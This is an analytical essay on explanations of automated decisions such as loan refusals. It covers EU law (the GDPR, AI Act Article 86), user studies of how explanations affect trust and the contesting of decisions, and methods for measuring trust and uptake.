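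The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a second right to an explanation. *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, where the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where no other EU law already provides one. Because the GDPR provision in CK's case concerns decisions made solely by automated means, Article 86 will probably matter most when a person makes the decision using a model's output.

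It is unclear how useful Article 86 is at present. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 and left Article 86 unchanged. However, it postponed the rules that determine which Annex III systems count as high-risk until 2 December 2027. It also exempts systems already on the market or in use by then, unless their design changes significantly, and gives those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. Someone refused a loan today can cite Article 86, which is formally in force, but may struggle to show that it covers the lender's system.

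In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, which represents consumer organisations from more than 30 European countries, argues that the Court's reading of "meaningful" should also apply to Article 86. It wants official guidelines requiring explanations that let people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked. This is a campaigner's reading of the law, though the shared wording gives it some support.

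### From understanding to trust

The Court ties intelligibility to the right to contest a decision, because people can't properly use that right unless they understand the reasons for the decision. The Court was not trying to make anyone trust credit agencies, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's ethical argument doesn't depend on trust either. They do say, without offering evidence, that people are more likely to trust explanations when they have a clearer sense of how the system decides. They compare this to learning the rules of a game instead of a single move.

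A fuller argument would be that people who understand a decision can check it against their own case, notice an improper reason, contest the decision, and predict how the system will treat them next time. If the decisions withstand that scrutiny and the predictions prove right, people have good reason to trust the system.

Checking works only if the explanation includes the relevant facts. An applicant who had already paid off the $20,000 could spot the bank's mistake from Explanation B but not from Explanation A, so the explanation that gives the main reason can be worse for finding errors. (Under the GDPR people can also ask to see the data itself.) The explanation must also be true. The Austrian court that referred CK's case saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet told her was contrary to the facts. The information said her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the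 refusal showed the opposite. She could see that something was wrong because the operator had turned her down. If the company had sent her a false account that was consistent with the refusal, she could not have detected the error by reading it carefully.

People can notice an improper reason only if they know what counts as improper and the explanation they receive includes that reason. Age is easy to spot in Explanation A. But unequal treatment often shows up only when people's explanations are compared. In Rawal and Lakkaraju's biased model, an applicant could have understood their own explanation perfectly and still not known that applicants of another race had to change half as many features.

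Contesting a decision also requires someone who will listen and has the power to change it. An Austrian court found in CK's favour in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, on the grounds that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough. The Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025. By then CK had spent more than five years trying to get an explanation and hadn't yet had a chance to use one, an experience that is unlikely to have made her more trusting.

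Understanding a system most clearly helps people predict its decisions. Someone who knows the bank's rule knows that each year of delay lowers an applicant's score by five points, as much as a $10,000 drop in annual income would, and that applying after 69 is useless. But people can predict a system's behaviour without trusting it. A 70-year-old who is certain of being refused has no reason to believe that the bank will treat their case properly.

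Checking, contesting and predicting decisions can therefore give people reasons to trust or distrust the system. An applicant who examines a sound decision and finds nothing wrong has more reason to trust the system that made it. Our 65-year-old, having learned that the bank deducted 325 points for age, should trust the system less. The argument supports the claim that understanding makes trust more warranted. Whether understanding also makes people more trusting overall depends on how many systems deserve trust. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh seem content with this, since they want people to receive even unwelcome explanations as "genuine grounds to trust or distrust the system".

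People may also react to an explanation in ways it doesn't justify. An applicant who learns that a bank judged them on three numbers might find that insultingly crude and trust the bank less, even if the rule is fair. Another might be so pleased to get a clear letter that they overlook the part about age.

### A reason with no remedy

Defenders of recourse can reply that a clear reason without a remedy may leave a person worse off. A 65-year-old who gets Explanation A learns that they are too old, but not what they could do to get the loan. If they conclude that the bank will never lend to them, they lose a loan they could have had by clearing the debt and earning $60,000. In a country where lenders may count age as they please, Explanation A doesn't even give them grounds for a complaint. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse because it lets people do something about harmful decisions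 instead of just suffering them.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh answer part of this by arguing that people also plan better when they know which possibilities are closed to them. A 72-year-old could repay every debt and still not get a loan from our bank, so learning this early would let them try another lender sooner. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would agree, since they want notices to warn people when recourse is probably not feasible. But this doesn't help the 65-year-old, who has a way to get the loan but would not learn of it from Explanation A.

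For such cases, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh would let the bank send both, as long as it always includes the real reason and calls Explanation B a recommendation. This settles most of the dispute when a notice has room for two messages, but the two sides still differ over which one the bank may leave out when it doesn't. An applicant who reads in the same letter that the bank would have said yes seven years ago and that they should now find $20,000 would also be better informed than one who received only the advice, but might be less inclined to follow it.

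## The view that explanations add little trust, or trust that is not deserved

Defenders of recourse and defenders of understanding disagree about what the bank's letter should contain, but both think a good letter can affect how much the applicant trusts the bank. Sceptics raise two objections. One is that the letter hardly matters, because people trust systems that give them what they want, systems they have seen work, and institutions they already think well of. The other is that a letter can raise trust in a bank that doesn't deserve it. These objections need separate evidence, because if explanations never affected trust, they couldn't create undeserved trust.

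### Accuracy against explanation

De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct comparison, reported in *AI Trust*. They recruited 215 people, 211 of whom passed the attention checks, to play an online game in which they decided whether to eat each of 12 mushrooms, shown one at a time. An AI system recommended eating or avoiding each mushroom, and after each choice the players learned whether they had chosen well. Everyone played twice, once with a model that was right 96% of the time in testing and once with a deliberately weakened model that was right 60% of the time.

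About a third of the players saw only the recommendation. Another third also saw how much each feature, such as odour or cap colour, had counted towards it. The rest saw the recommendation with counterfactual explanations. After each game, players rated the system from 0 to 7 on eight traits, such as reliability and competence, and the average was their trust rating.

| Explanation | Trust rating | Advice followed, accurate model | Advice followed, inaccurate model |
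|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.50 | 84% | 84% |
| Counterfactual | 4.60 | 84% | 81% |
| Feature importance | 4.98 | 93% | 75% |

Feature importance raised the trust rating by 0.48 points compared with no explanation. Counterfactuals raised it by 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The model's accuracy mattered more than either. The average rating was 5.34 for the accurate model and 4.05 for the inaccurate one. When de Brito Duarte and colleagues asked players directly how much they trusted the system, accuracy again had a large effect, but the type of explanation had no significant effect.

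They report the size of each effect as a partial eta squared:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}}$$

Here *SS*<sub>effect</sub> is the variation in ratings associated with the factor and *SS*<sub>error</sub> is the unexplained variation. The result was 0.46 for accuracy and 0.033 for explanation, but this 14-fold ratio overstates how much more accuracy mattered. Everyone used both models, so differences in how trusting people are in general don't count as error when comparing models, but they do when comparing explanations. In points on the rating scale, the effect of accuracy was a little under three times that of feature importance. The accuracy gap of 36 percentage points was also very wide, and a narrower one would probably have mattered less.

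Counterfactuals may have done badly because players didn't find them helpful. Players who saw them rated their own understanding of the system at 3.99, compared with 4.00 for no explanation and 4.70 for feature importance. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about counterfactuals that people do understand. It also used decisions about mushrooms, so the counterfactuals couldn't show people how to change a decision about themselves. By contrast, Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, found interactive counterfactuals well ahead of feature importance in a simulated loan task, but the study had only 15 participants for four types of explanation, too few to be strong evidence.

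Accuracy also affected trust more than explanations did in a task closer to hiring. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an algorithm's suitability scores. Participants' trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 when the scores were accurate and 2.53 when they were 40% too low. Seeing an explanation barely changed the trust they reported.

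Both experiments gave people some way to judge the system's accuracy. The mushroom players got feedback after every choice, and the recruiters had the applicants' CVs. Our 65-year-old loan applicant has neither kind of evidence, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will find out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Getting what you asked for

Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, tested how much that answer matters. They asked 929 adults in Germany for their preferences on tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. An AI system then appeared to share out what was available among about 40 people. Each participant got what they wanted in two of these four situations. Some participants received no explanation, some a short description of the factors the system weighed, and others a long technical account with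 a diagram of a neural network.

People who got what they wanted trusted the system more, thought it fairer, accepted its decision more readily and were more willing to use it again. The explanations had no overall effect on any of these. Esch and colleagues could say this with some confidence because they used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model that includes an effect with how well they fit one that leaves it out. A Bayes factor well above 1 is evidence for an effect, and one close to 0 is evidence against it. For trust, it was about 10<sup>155</sup> for the outcome and below 0.001 for the explanation. (These figures measure the strength of the evidence and not the size of the effect.)

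The outcome also seems to matter more than who decides. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, by Esch, Fares and colleagues, 329 students received university course topics through the same procedure, but some thought a lecturer had assigned the topics and others thought an AI system had. Their reactions depended on whether they liked their topic.

An older study suggests that the kind of decision also matters. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed 325 people fictional cases about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts, all with bad outcomes for the person concerned. One of their four explanation styles stated how much each input would have had to differ to change the decision, so it was close to a counterfactual. When each participant saw only one style, the style mostly made no significant difference to how just they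 thought the decisions were. Differences between the scenarios outweighed any effect of style. Binns and colleagues had already dropped a scenario about airlines bumping passengers off overbooked flights, because almost everyone in their first study thought it very unfair whatever the explanation.

Explanation style did matter when 65 other people saw all four explanations of the same decision side by side. They thought a decision was less fair when the explanation compared the person with a similar past customer than when it said what would have changed the result. One participant in the earlier interviews approved of a lender that would "reject him, but give him alternatives". But most applicants have no other explanation to compare theirs with, so the weaker result is probably closer to real life.

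There is less evidence about institutions. The scenarios in Binns and colleagues' study differed in both the decision-maker and the stakes, so they can't isolate the effect of a bank's reputation. Some evidence suggests that institutions can't gain trust through assurances alone. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a survey of nearly 250 people who had just been accepted or rejected in an online job-application exercise. The researchers concluded that applicants won't believe an employer who assures them its AI is unbiased, and may resent the attempt. An explanation might work better, because it gives reasons and an assurance doesn't.

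### After a refusal

Defenders of explanations can reply that a small average gain in trust can hide a large gain among the people who need explanations. Applicants who get a loan seldom wonder why. Suppose a bank approves four out of five applicants, and its explanations raise trust by one point among those it refuses and not at all among the others. The average gain would be only 0.2 points.

Esch and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust more after a bad outcome than after a good one, because research on decisions made by humans had suggested this. In their study of 929 people, they found evidence against it.

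That seriously weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. From the short explanation in the workplace case, participants learned which factors the system considered, such as experience and preferred way of working, and that it weighed them against the places available. This is like telling our applicant that the bank looks at age, income and debt, without explaining why this applicant failed or what would have made the difference. Esch and colleagues acknowledge that they explained how the system decides, not why it reached a particular result. The participants also knew that the decisions wouldn't affect them. Someone who has really lost a kindergarten place may read the letter more closely than they did.

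Other research suggests that explanations can affect trust in some settings. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists a 2025 study that repeated an earlier experiment on automated decisions and again found that explaining the algorithm raised public trust. The entry records the outcome as mixed. Unlike the original, the replication also found that the algorithm's accessibility mattered.

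Whether a decision surprises the applicant may matter more than whether it is a refusal. *The Impact of an Explanation-Induced Expectation Violation in Explainable AI* (de Zoeten, 2024) suggests that explanations may have an effect only when the person did not expect the result. An applicant who knew the application was weak has little need of an explanation. De Zoeten also found that a surprising explanation lowers trust and makes the system seem less fair. Explanation A could easily have this effect on someone who assumed that banks look at income and debt. So even if explanations have large effects after a refusal, some of those effects will be negative.

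Sceptics claim that explanations affect trust much less than the decision's outcome does, so a small rise in trust from explanations would not refute them. Testing the claim would require an experiment, unlike any of those above, in which people face a real decision and receive either a specific counterfactual or no reason. If the counterfactual closed much of the gap in trust between refused and approved applicants, the claim would be false.

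### Trust the system has not earned

De Brito Duarte and colleagues also conclude that explanations seem to cause over-reliance, which means depending on a system more than its performance justifies, because feature importance raised trust ratings by about as much for the inaccurate model as for the accurate one. But players who saw feature importance followed 93% of the accurate model's advice and only 75% of the inaccurate model's, while those with no explanation followed 84% of each model's advice. Since over-reliance is about what people do, the experiment is better evidence that feature importance reduced it. Counterfactuals again had little effect.

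Hunsicker and colleagues' recruitment task provides better evidence of over-reliance. Half of the participants saw a bar chart showing how five features, including final grade and English skills, had raised or lowered each applicant's score. When the scores were wrong, the charts were wrong in the same direction. For example, one applicant was fluent in English and had above-average grades, but the chart showed both lowering the score. Participants could have noticed the error by comparing the chart with the CV.

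The charts did not help people catch errors, although Hunsicker and colleagues had expected them to. People who saw the charts found the wrong scores no more surprising than other participants did, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores. They also felt they understood the algorithm better. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make a system seem trustworthy whatever the explanation contains. This part of their analysis was exploratory.

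The participants in both studies were taking advice. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's financial regulator, put people in the position of the applicant. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that they had applied for credit and to accept or challenge five decisions, with a payment for each correct answer. Three of the decisions were wrongful refusals:

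- The lender had wrongly recorded that someone had a debt with a collection agency.
- The algorithm had refused someone who earned £180,000 by looking only at past debt collections.
- The algorithm had ignored relevant facts about someone else, including an income of £280,000.

One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, but not how it used them. Other groups learned which features it used and how much each counted, and one of these groups also saw the exact rule behind the decision.

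| Explanation | Challenged wrong data | Challenged reliance on one feature | Challenged ignoring relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of available data | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Features used, with importance, averages and sources | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| The same, plus the exact rule | 93% | 59% | 31% |

Knowing more about the algorithm's reasoning helped people slightly with the data error but made them much worse at challenging bad reasoning. Yet they felt more confident about challenging incorrect decisions. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who saw the reasoning checked whether the lender had followed it rather than whether it made sense. If our bank sent out its full scoring rule, the 65-year-old could add up the points, get 65, and conclude that the refusal was correct without asking why the rule subtracts five points for each year of age.

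This finding is a problem for the understanding-first view, which relies on people using what they learn to contest bad decisions. However, everyone in the experiment received some explanation, so it can't show that explanations are worse than no explanation. None of the explanations was counterfactual, and feeling able to challenge a lender is different from trusting one. Still, accepting a wrongful refusal because the reasoning looks orderly is very close to what the sceptics fear.

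### Who chooses the explanation

Institutions usually choose which explanations they send, and they may have goals other than informing the applicant. A bank may want fewer complaints, or to keep a refused customer's savings account. Because many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, the bank can pick one that serves those goals without lying, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. People who control a model can also deliberately make its counterfactual explanations misleading.

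Explanations could become a source of income. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, describe a platform on which advertisers would bid to place adverts beside them. For example, a job applicant might read that knowing the programming language Python would have secured an interview, and a company that teaches Python might pay to advertise next to that explanation. Greene and colleagues think this could give companies a reason to offer explanations, which consumers rarely get at present, but could also defeat the purpose of explanations.

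In our bank example, a debt adviser might pay to advertise beside Explanation B. Explanation A would earn the bank nothing, because no product can make the applicant seven years younger. The bank would then have a financial reason to prefer actionable explanations, whether or not they help applicants.

A bank that sold adverts alongside its explanations would also have a reason to pad them. Greene and colleagues call an explanation a "spam explanation" if it has unnecessary features added to raise its market value. A 50-year-old who earns $20,000 and owes $45,000 could get our bank's loan by owing $9,000 less. If the bank told them to earn $5,000 more as well, it could sell a second advert to a training company. The advice would work, but the applicant would do more than they needed to. A bank that earned money from every explanation of a refusal might also become less willing to approve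 people.

Greene and colleagues simulated some of these effects with real lending data. They explored a possible business and did not show that lenders already behave this way.

### Better explanations or fewer

Someone could accept that explanations sometimes create undeserved trust and conclude that people need better explanations. The experiments offer some support for this conclusion, because different explanations had very different effects. In the mushroom game, feature importance explanations helped people tell a good model from a bad one. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to question the algorithm's reasoning when they saw a plain list of data than when they saw a detailed account of how the algorithm worked.

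But asking customers won't be enough to find out which explanations are better. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, 62% of the people who saw the plain list said it gave them sufficient information, compared with about 78% of those who saw the exact rule. A lender that relied on customer feedback would therefore choose the exact rule, which left people least able to spot a bad refusal. The reply works only if lenders, or their regulators, test what people do with explanations as well as whether they like them.

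One clear example is enough to show that an explanation can raise undeserved trust, so no single experiment could refute that claim. A more useful claim is that the explanations institutions actually send tend to raise trust in bad systems about as much as in good ones. This would be false if those explanations consistently made affected people trust sound systems more and unsound ones less, and if people who received them challenged more wrongful refusals without also challenging more correct ones. The behaviour of the mushroom players who saw feature importance fits the first condition, but they were taking advice about mushrooms, not receiving an institution's decision about themselves. The players who saw counterfactuals behaved much like those who saw no explanation.

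## How studies measure trust and uptake

In the mushroom game, a researcher would have concluded from the ratings alone that feature importance makes people trust good and bad models alike, but from the choices alone that it helps people tell good models from bad ones.

A study's findings can depend on whether it asks people about trust or observes their behavior. Most standard methods suit people who use an automated system as a tool, and need to be adapted for people whom a system has turned down.

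### Trust scales and single ratings

A trust scale is a list of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Sunny used eight statements adapted from a scale by Hoffman and colleagues. The table lists shortened versions, with the answers our 65-year-old might give after reading Explanation A.

| Statement | Answer (1 to 5) | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| I am confident in it and feel that it works well | 2 | 2 |
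| Its outputs are very predictable | 5 | 5 |
| It is very reliable | 3 | 3 |
| I feel safe relying on it for the right answers | 2 | 2 |
| It works very quickly | 5 | 5 |
| I am wary of it | 4 | 2 |
| It does the task better than a novice would | 4 | 4 |
| I like using it for decisions | 1 | 1 |

The statement about being wary comes from another trust scale, by Jian and colleagues. Agreeing with it signals distrust, so researchers subtract the answer from 6 before they take the average. If *a* is the answer to each statement, the trust score is

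$$T = \frac{1}{8}\left(\sum_{i \neq 6} a_i + (6 - a_6)\right) = \frac{24}{8} = 3$$

This puts the applicant exactly in the middle of the scale, which is misleading. The answers about confidence, safety and wariness, which come closest to measuring trust as willingness to depend on the bank's model, average 2. The answers about predictability, speed and beating a novice average 4.7. An applicant can think the model is fast, predictable and better than a trainee loan officer, and still not want it to decide their application.

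Averaging several answers does have an advantage. Any one answer depends partly on chance, such as how the person happened to read the question, and some of this noise cancels out over several questions. Psychologists often estimate how consistent a scale is with

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

where *k* is the number of statements and *r̄* is the average correlation between the answers to any two of them. If the average correlation is 0.4, the consistency of a single statement is 0.4 and that of eight statements is 0.84. But a high figure shows only that people's answers rise and fall together. They might do so because of trust, or because people who have just been given what they wanted agree with anything nice about the system.

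The task people do before filling in the scale can also affect their answers. In *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) used Hoffman and colleagues' scale with 180 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers saw details of three people at a time and had to pick the one whose outcome a model would predict most confidently. Half the workers judged a model that predicted income, and the other half judged one that predicted whether an employee would leave. Two thirds also saw counterfactuals that showed what would have raised or lowered the model's confidence, and they gave the model higher trust ratings than the rest did.

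The other third had very little information to base their answers on. They could say that they didn't have enough information. A wrong guess lost them two points, a right one earned only one, and the points determined their bonus. They then rated how much they trusted the model, so some of the difference in trust may come from how frustrating the task was without an explanation.

Many studies measure each quality with a single question. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each rated 12 counterfactuals. One of the five questions was "Is the provided explanation satisfying?", with four answers from "definitely yes" to "definitely no" and an option for people who didn't know. Short questions let researchers collect ratings of many explanations without tiring participants.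 However, this one measures what people think of the explanation rather than whether they trust the decision. Our applicant could find a letter satisfying because it exposed a fault in the bank's decision.

A single question and a longer scale can also give different results, as they did for feature importance in the mushroom game. The experiment can't show whether the direct question was too crude to detect the small rise on the eight-trait scale or the eight traits measured something other than trust.

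Even a study that asks about "trust" may not measure whether people trust the decision-maker. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for the belief that the suggested changes would bring about the desired outcome. By this definition, our applicant trusts Explanation B if they believe that paying off the debt and earning $10,000 more would get them the loan. They could believe this and also believe that the bank is cheating them. The study's question about understandability is also narrow, covering only the phrasing of the explanation.

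Researchers can likewise measure understanding by asking people or by testing them. Sunny asked people whether they agreed that the explanation had shown them how the tool works. Le and colleagues tested whether people could predict what the model would do. Testing gives better evidence because people can overestimate their understanding, as did those who saw the charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' recruitment task.

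### Delegation and weight of advice

Röber and colleagues write that rating scales can be unreliable and biased, and that people misinterpret the answer options. They preferred to measure delegation, the share of house-price estimates that a person hands over to the model.

Delegation shows a real choice, but that choice depends on people's opinions of both the model and themselves. Suppose two people think the model gets within $20,000 of a house's true price 60% of the time. One has never bought a house, expects to get that close 30% of the time, and delegates. The other is an estate agent who expects to get that close 80% of the time, so he makes his own estimate. An explanation could therefore increase delegation by making people doubt their own judgement, even if their opinion of the model doesn't change.

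Weight of advice measures how far someone moves towards a model's advice after seeing it. The person first makes an estimate alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final estimate:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Say someone first values a house at $300,000, the model suggests $400,000, and the person settles on $360,000. The weight of advice is 60,000 / 100,000 = 0.6, because they moved 60% of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means they ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative value means they moved away from it.

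The first estimate makes this measure more informative than counting how often people agree with a model, because someone who would have said $400,000 anyway agrees with the model without relying on it. The formula then divides by zero, so researchers have to leave the case out. First estimates that are close to the advice also cause problems. If the model had suggested $302,000 and the person had moved from $300,000 to $310,000, the weight of advice would be 5, and a few values like that can distort an average.

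Weight of advice doesn't show whether moving toward the advice made the person's estimate more accurate. In the first example, it is 0.6 whether the house was worth $390,000 or $310,000. The person cut their error from $90,000 to $30,000 if the house was worth $390,000, but increased it from $10,000 to $50,000 if it was worth $310,000.

### Why more reliance is not better trust

To find out whether trust is warranted, researchers need to compare what people do when the model is right with what they do when it is wrong. For example, two groups might each receive a model's yes-or-no advice on the same 100 cases, 80 of which the model gets right.

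| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice when it was right (80 cases) | 72 (90%) | 76 (95%) |
| Followed the advice when it was wrong (20 cases) | 18 (90%) | 4 (20%) |
| Followed the advice overall | 90 | 80 |
| Made the right decision | 74 | 92 |

Group A's members follow 90% of the model's advice, whether it is good or bad, and would have made six more correct decisions by following the model every time. Group B's members follow nearly all the good advice and reject most of the bad. Because Group A relies on the model more overall, researchers who reported only overall reliance would conclude that A had the better explanation.

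A simple measure of this difference is

$$D = P(\text{follow} \mid \text{model right}) - P(\text{follow} \mid \text{model wrong})$$

which is 0 for Group A and 75 percentage points for Group B. Someone who always follows the model scores 0, and so does someone who never does.

This measure can mislead if Group B knows more about the subject than Group A, because its members might have spotted the bad advice without any explanation. Researchers can address this by assigning people to groups at random and including a group that gets no explanation. They also need enough cases in which the model is wrong. If a model is right 98% of the time, 100 cases would contain only about two errors, and the result would depend mostly on chance.

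Studies need to collect trust ratings for more than one system, because ratings of a single system can't show whether people have become better at deciding what to trust or just more trusting.

### From house prices to refused applicants

Someone who uses a model to estimate house prices wants an accurate figure, so they only have to judge whether the model is competent. Our 65-year-old also has to judge whether the bank's model treats people fairly. If older borrowers did default more often, a rule that deducted points for age could predict defaults accurately and still be unfair to this applicant.

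An applicant can't ignore the bank's decision, so going along with a refusal may show only that the bank has the money. Readers don't have to do anything about an explanation of a house price, but an applicant who follows Explanation B has to find $20,000 and a better-paid job.

If an explanation leads people to delegate more house-price estimates to an automated system, that is only weak evidence of how refused applicants would respond to it. It may still show that people find one format easier to use than another, which would help researchers choose a format to test on applicants. For an applicant, the closest equivalent to delegation is choosing an automated decision when a human one is available.

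*Article by Prof. Peters in the journal Information Systems Frontiers*, from Universität der Bundeswehr München, describes a review of 107 experiments with users of AI explanations. The reviewers distinguish what people see, what they think of it, how they respond, and what results. They conclude that researchers still lack a clear account of how each leads to the next. Studies of refused applicants need separate measures for each form of uptake and for contesting the decision.

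Researchers can ask applicants whether they accept the reason the bank gave, but "accept" can mean different things. An applicant who says yes might believe the reason is the real one, think it is a good one, or just be too tired to argue. After reading Explanation A, our applicant might be quite sure that age was the real reason and think it a terrible one. A study can record both views by asking about belief and approval separately. If it asks only about "acceptance", the answer will depend on which meaning the applicant had in mind.

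**Perceived fairness.** *Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* reviews 58 studies and finds that they define and measure fairness in very different ways. Nearly all the evidence comes from Western democracies. People can judge whether the result was fair, whether the procedure was fair, or whether the bank treated them with respect, and an explanation may affect only one of these judgments. Fairness ratings also have the same weakness as trust ratings, since Explanation B could be rated fairer than Explanation A precisely because it doesn't mention age.

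**Intention to act.** Researchers can easily ask people how likely they are to make the suggested changes, and the answers can show whether people think a suggestion is hopeless. The answers are much less useful for predicting what people will do. People can tick "very likely" without committing to anything, and an applicant who means it may still be unable to find the money. Researchers can get somewhat better answers by asking about particular steps and dates, such as whether the applicant plans to call a debt adviser this month, and then checking a month later.

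**Actual reapplication** is the most direct evidence of uptake, but researchers currently have hardly any way to collect it. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) reports no known public dataset of real people receiving recourse. Even the field's standard example, a bank that tells refused applicants how to get a loan, does not seem to exist outside the research literature. The closest real practice is giving applicants a reason code, such as "too many bankcards with high balance compared to credit limit".

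Buszydlik (2024), in *Finding Recourse for Algorithmic Recourse*, reviewed 127 publications and likewise found that researchers had barely explored how recourse would work in real institutions. He then examined a model that a large Dutch city had developed to help detect welfare fraud, and built a simulation tool for studying recourse in such settings. A simulation can show what would happen to a system if people acted on its advice, but it can't measure uptake, because the researcher has to specify how many people will act.

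If a lender did cooperate, it could send different explanations to refused applicants at random and record who reapplied. Suppose 100 people receive Explanation B, 12 reapply within two years, and 9 of those get the loan. The success rate is 75% among people who reapplied and 9% among everyone who received the explanation. Both figures are correct, but a lender would probably publicize the higher one. Some of the other 88 may have lacked the money, borrowed elsewhere, or no longer wanted a loan. Researchers would have to ask them, because the bank's records would not show why they didn't reapply.

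**Contesting.** Researchers can count complaints and appeals, but appeals might fall either because an explanation satisfied people or because it discouraged them. Belton and colleagues avoided this problem by including wrongful refusals in their experiment, so they knew which decisions people ought to challenge. The measure *D* also works here if the share of wrongful refusals that people challenge replaces the share of good advice they follow, and the share of correct refusals they challenge replaces the share of bad advice they follow. If an explanation raises the share of wrongful refusals challenged from 50% to 70% and the share of correct refusals challenged from 10% to 30%, people are challenging more refusals but are no better at spotting mistakes.

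Outside an experiment, it is much harder to know which refusals were wrongful. Contesting a real decision also takes time, confidence and often a lawyer. Few people would persist for as long as CK did, even if they were sure the company was wrong.

**Choosing a human or an automated process.** A study can let people choose whether a human or an automated process will decide their next application. As long as the choice is real, this gives affected people an option similar to the one the house-price estimators had. In the more common design, researchers tell some people that a human decided and others that an AI did, as in the experiment with students' course topics by Esch, Fares and colleagues. That design shows how people react to each kind of decision-maker, but participants don't choose between them.

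People's choices also depend on what they think of the alternative. An applicant who expects a loan officer to be prejudiced may pick the model without having a high opinion of it, and another may pick it because it answers within a minute. Researchers can reduce these problems by making both options equally fast and asking people why they chose the one they did.

### Imagined refusals and paid participants

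Most of the evidence about affected people comes from participants who imagine being affected, as in experiments by VanNostrand and colleagues and by Belton and colleagues. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) explains why research on recourse lacked realistic tests. Researchers would have to make people feel that a machine had treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives, and it would be hard to get an ethics committee to approve that.

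Asking participants to imagine a refusal probably makes some measures too high and others too low. People who have lost nothing are likely to be less angry than real applicants, so their ratings of trust and fairness may be too high. They are also likely to overestimate what they would do, such as repaying $20,000, because they don't have to do it. But they may skim an explanation that a real applicant would read several times, so a study could underestimate how much a good explanation helps. Simply lowering the results can't correct for all of these errors.

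Paid online participants differ from refused applicants in other ways. They have usually filled in many forms on a screen, and they get their fee whether or not the fictional bank approves the loan. Le and colleagues accepted only workers with a strong record on earlier tasks, which tends to improve answer quality but makes the sample less like the public. Even so, they discarded 88 of the 1,200 written answers they analysed because of poor quality. Both Le and colleagues and Belton and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers, which give participants a reason to concentrate but not to care about the loan.

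Participants in these studies often know more about the subject than an applicant would. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, 57 of which reported how much participants knew about the field, such as medicine or finance. Of those 57, 35 used experts and only 2 used people with no knowledge of the field.

The same review found that 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants. Small studies can detect only large effects. Researchers measure the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect with a one-sided test at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs about

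$$n \approx \frac{12.4}{d^2}$$

people in each group. Le and colleagues observed effects of about 0.7, calculated that they needed 26 to 29 people per group, and used 30. An effect of 0.2 would need about 310 per group. A study with 100 people in two groups has a good chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but it would usually miss anything much smaller. When such a study finds "no significant effect" of an explanation on trust, the effect may be small or there may be none, and the study can't tell which.

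Nearly all of these experiments also take place in one sitting. Le and colleagues gave people 30 minutes. Our applicant might read the letter, show it to a relative a month later, and spend two years paying off the debt before finding out whether the bank's explanation was useful. Their trust in the bank on the day of the letter may have little to do with their trust after the second decision. The mushroom players had at least some experience of the system when they rated it, while people who rate a bank right after reading about it can report only a first impression.

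*What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (2024) observes that user studies of explanations often contradict one another, partly because their procedures differ slightly, and that researchers often neglect the context in which people receive an explanation. Two sound studies can therefore disagree about whether counterfactuals increase trust, for example, if one used a scale that includes speed and predictability and the other counted how many estimates participants delegated.

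### How many papers test explanations on people

Published figures for the share of counterfactual research that involves users range from 7% to 31%. They all come from a single 2021 survey of 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, but they measure different things.

| What the researchers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Ran any user study of counterfactual explanations | 31% (36 of 117 papers) |
| Tested a specific method with users | 21% |
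| Compared a method with another one in a user study | 7% (7 of 100 methods) |

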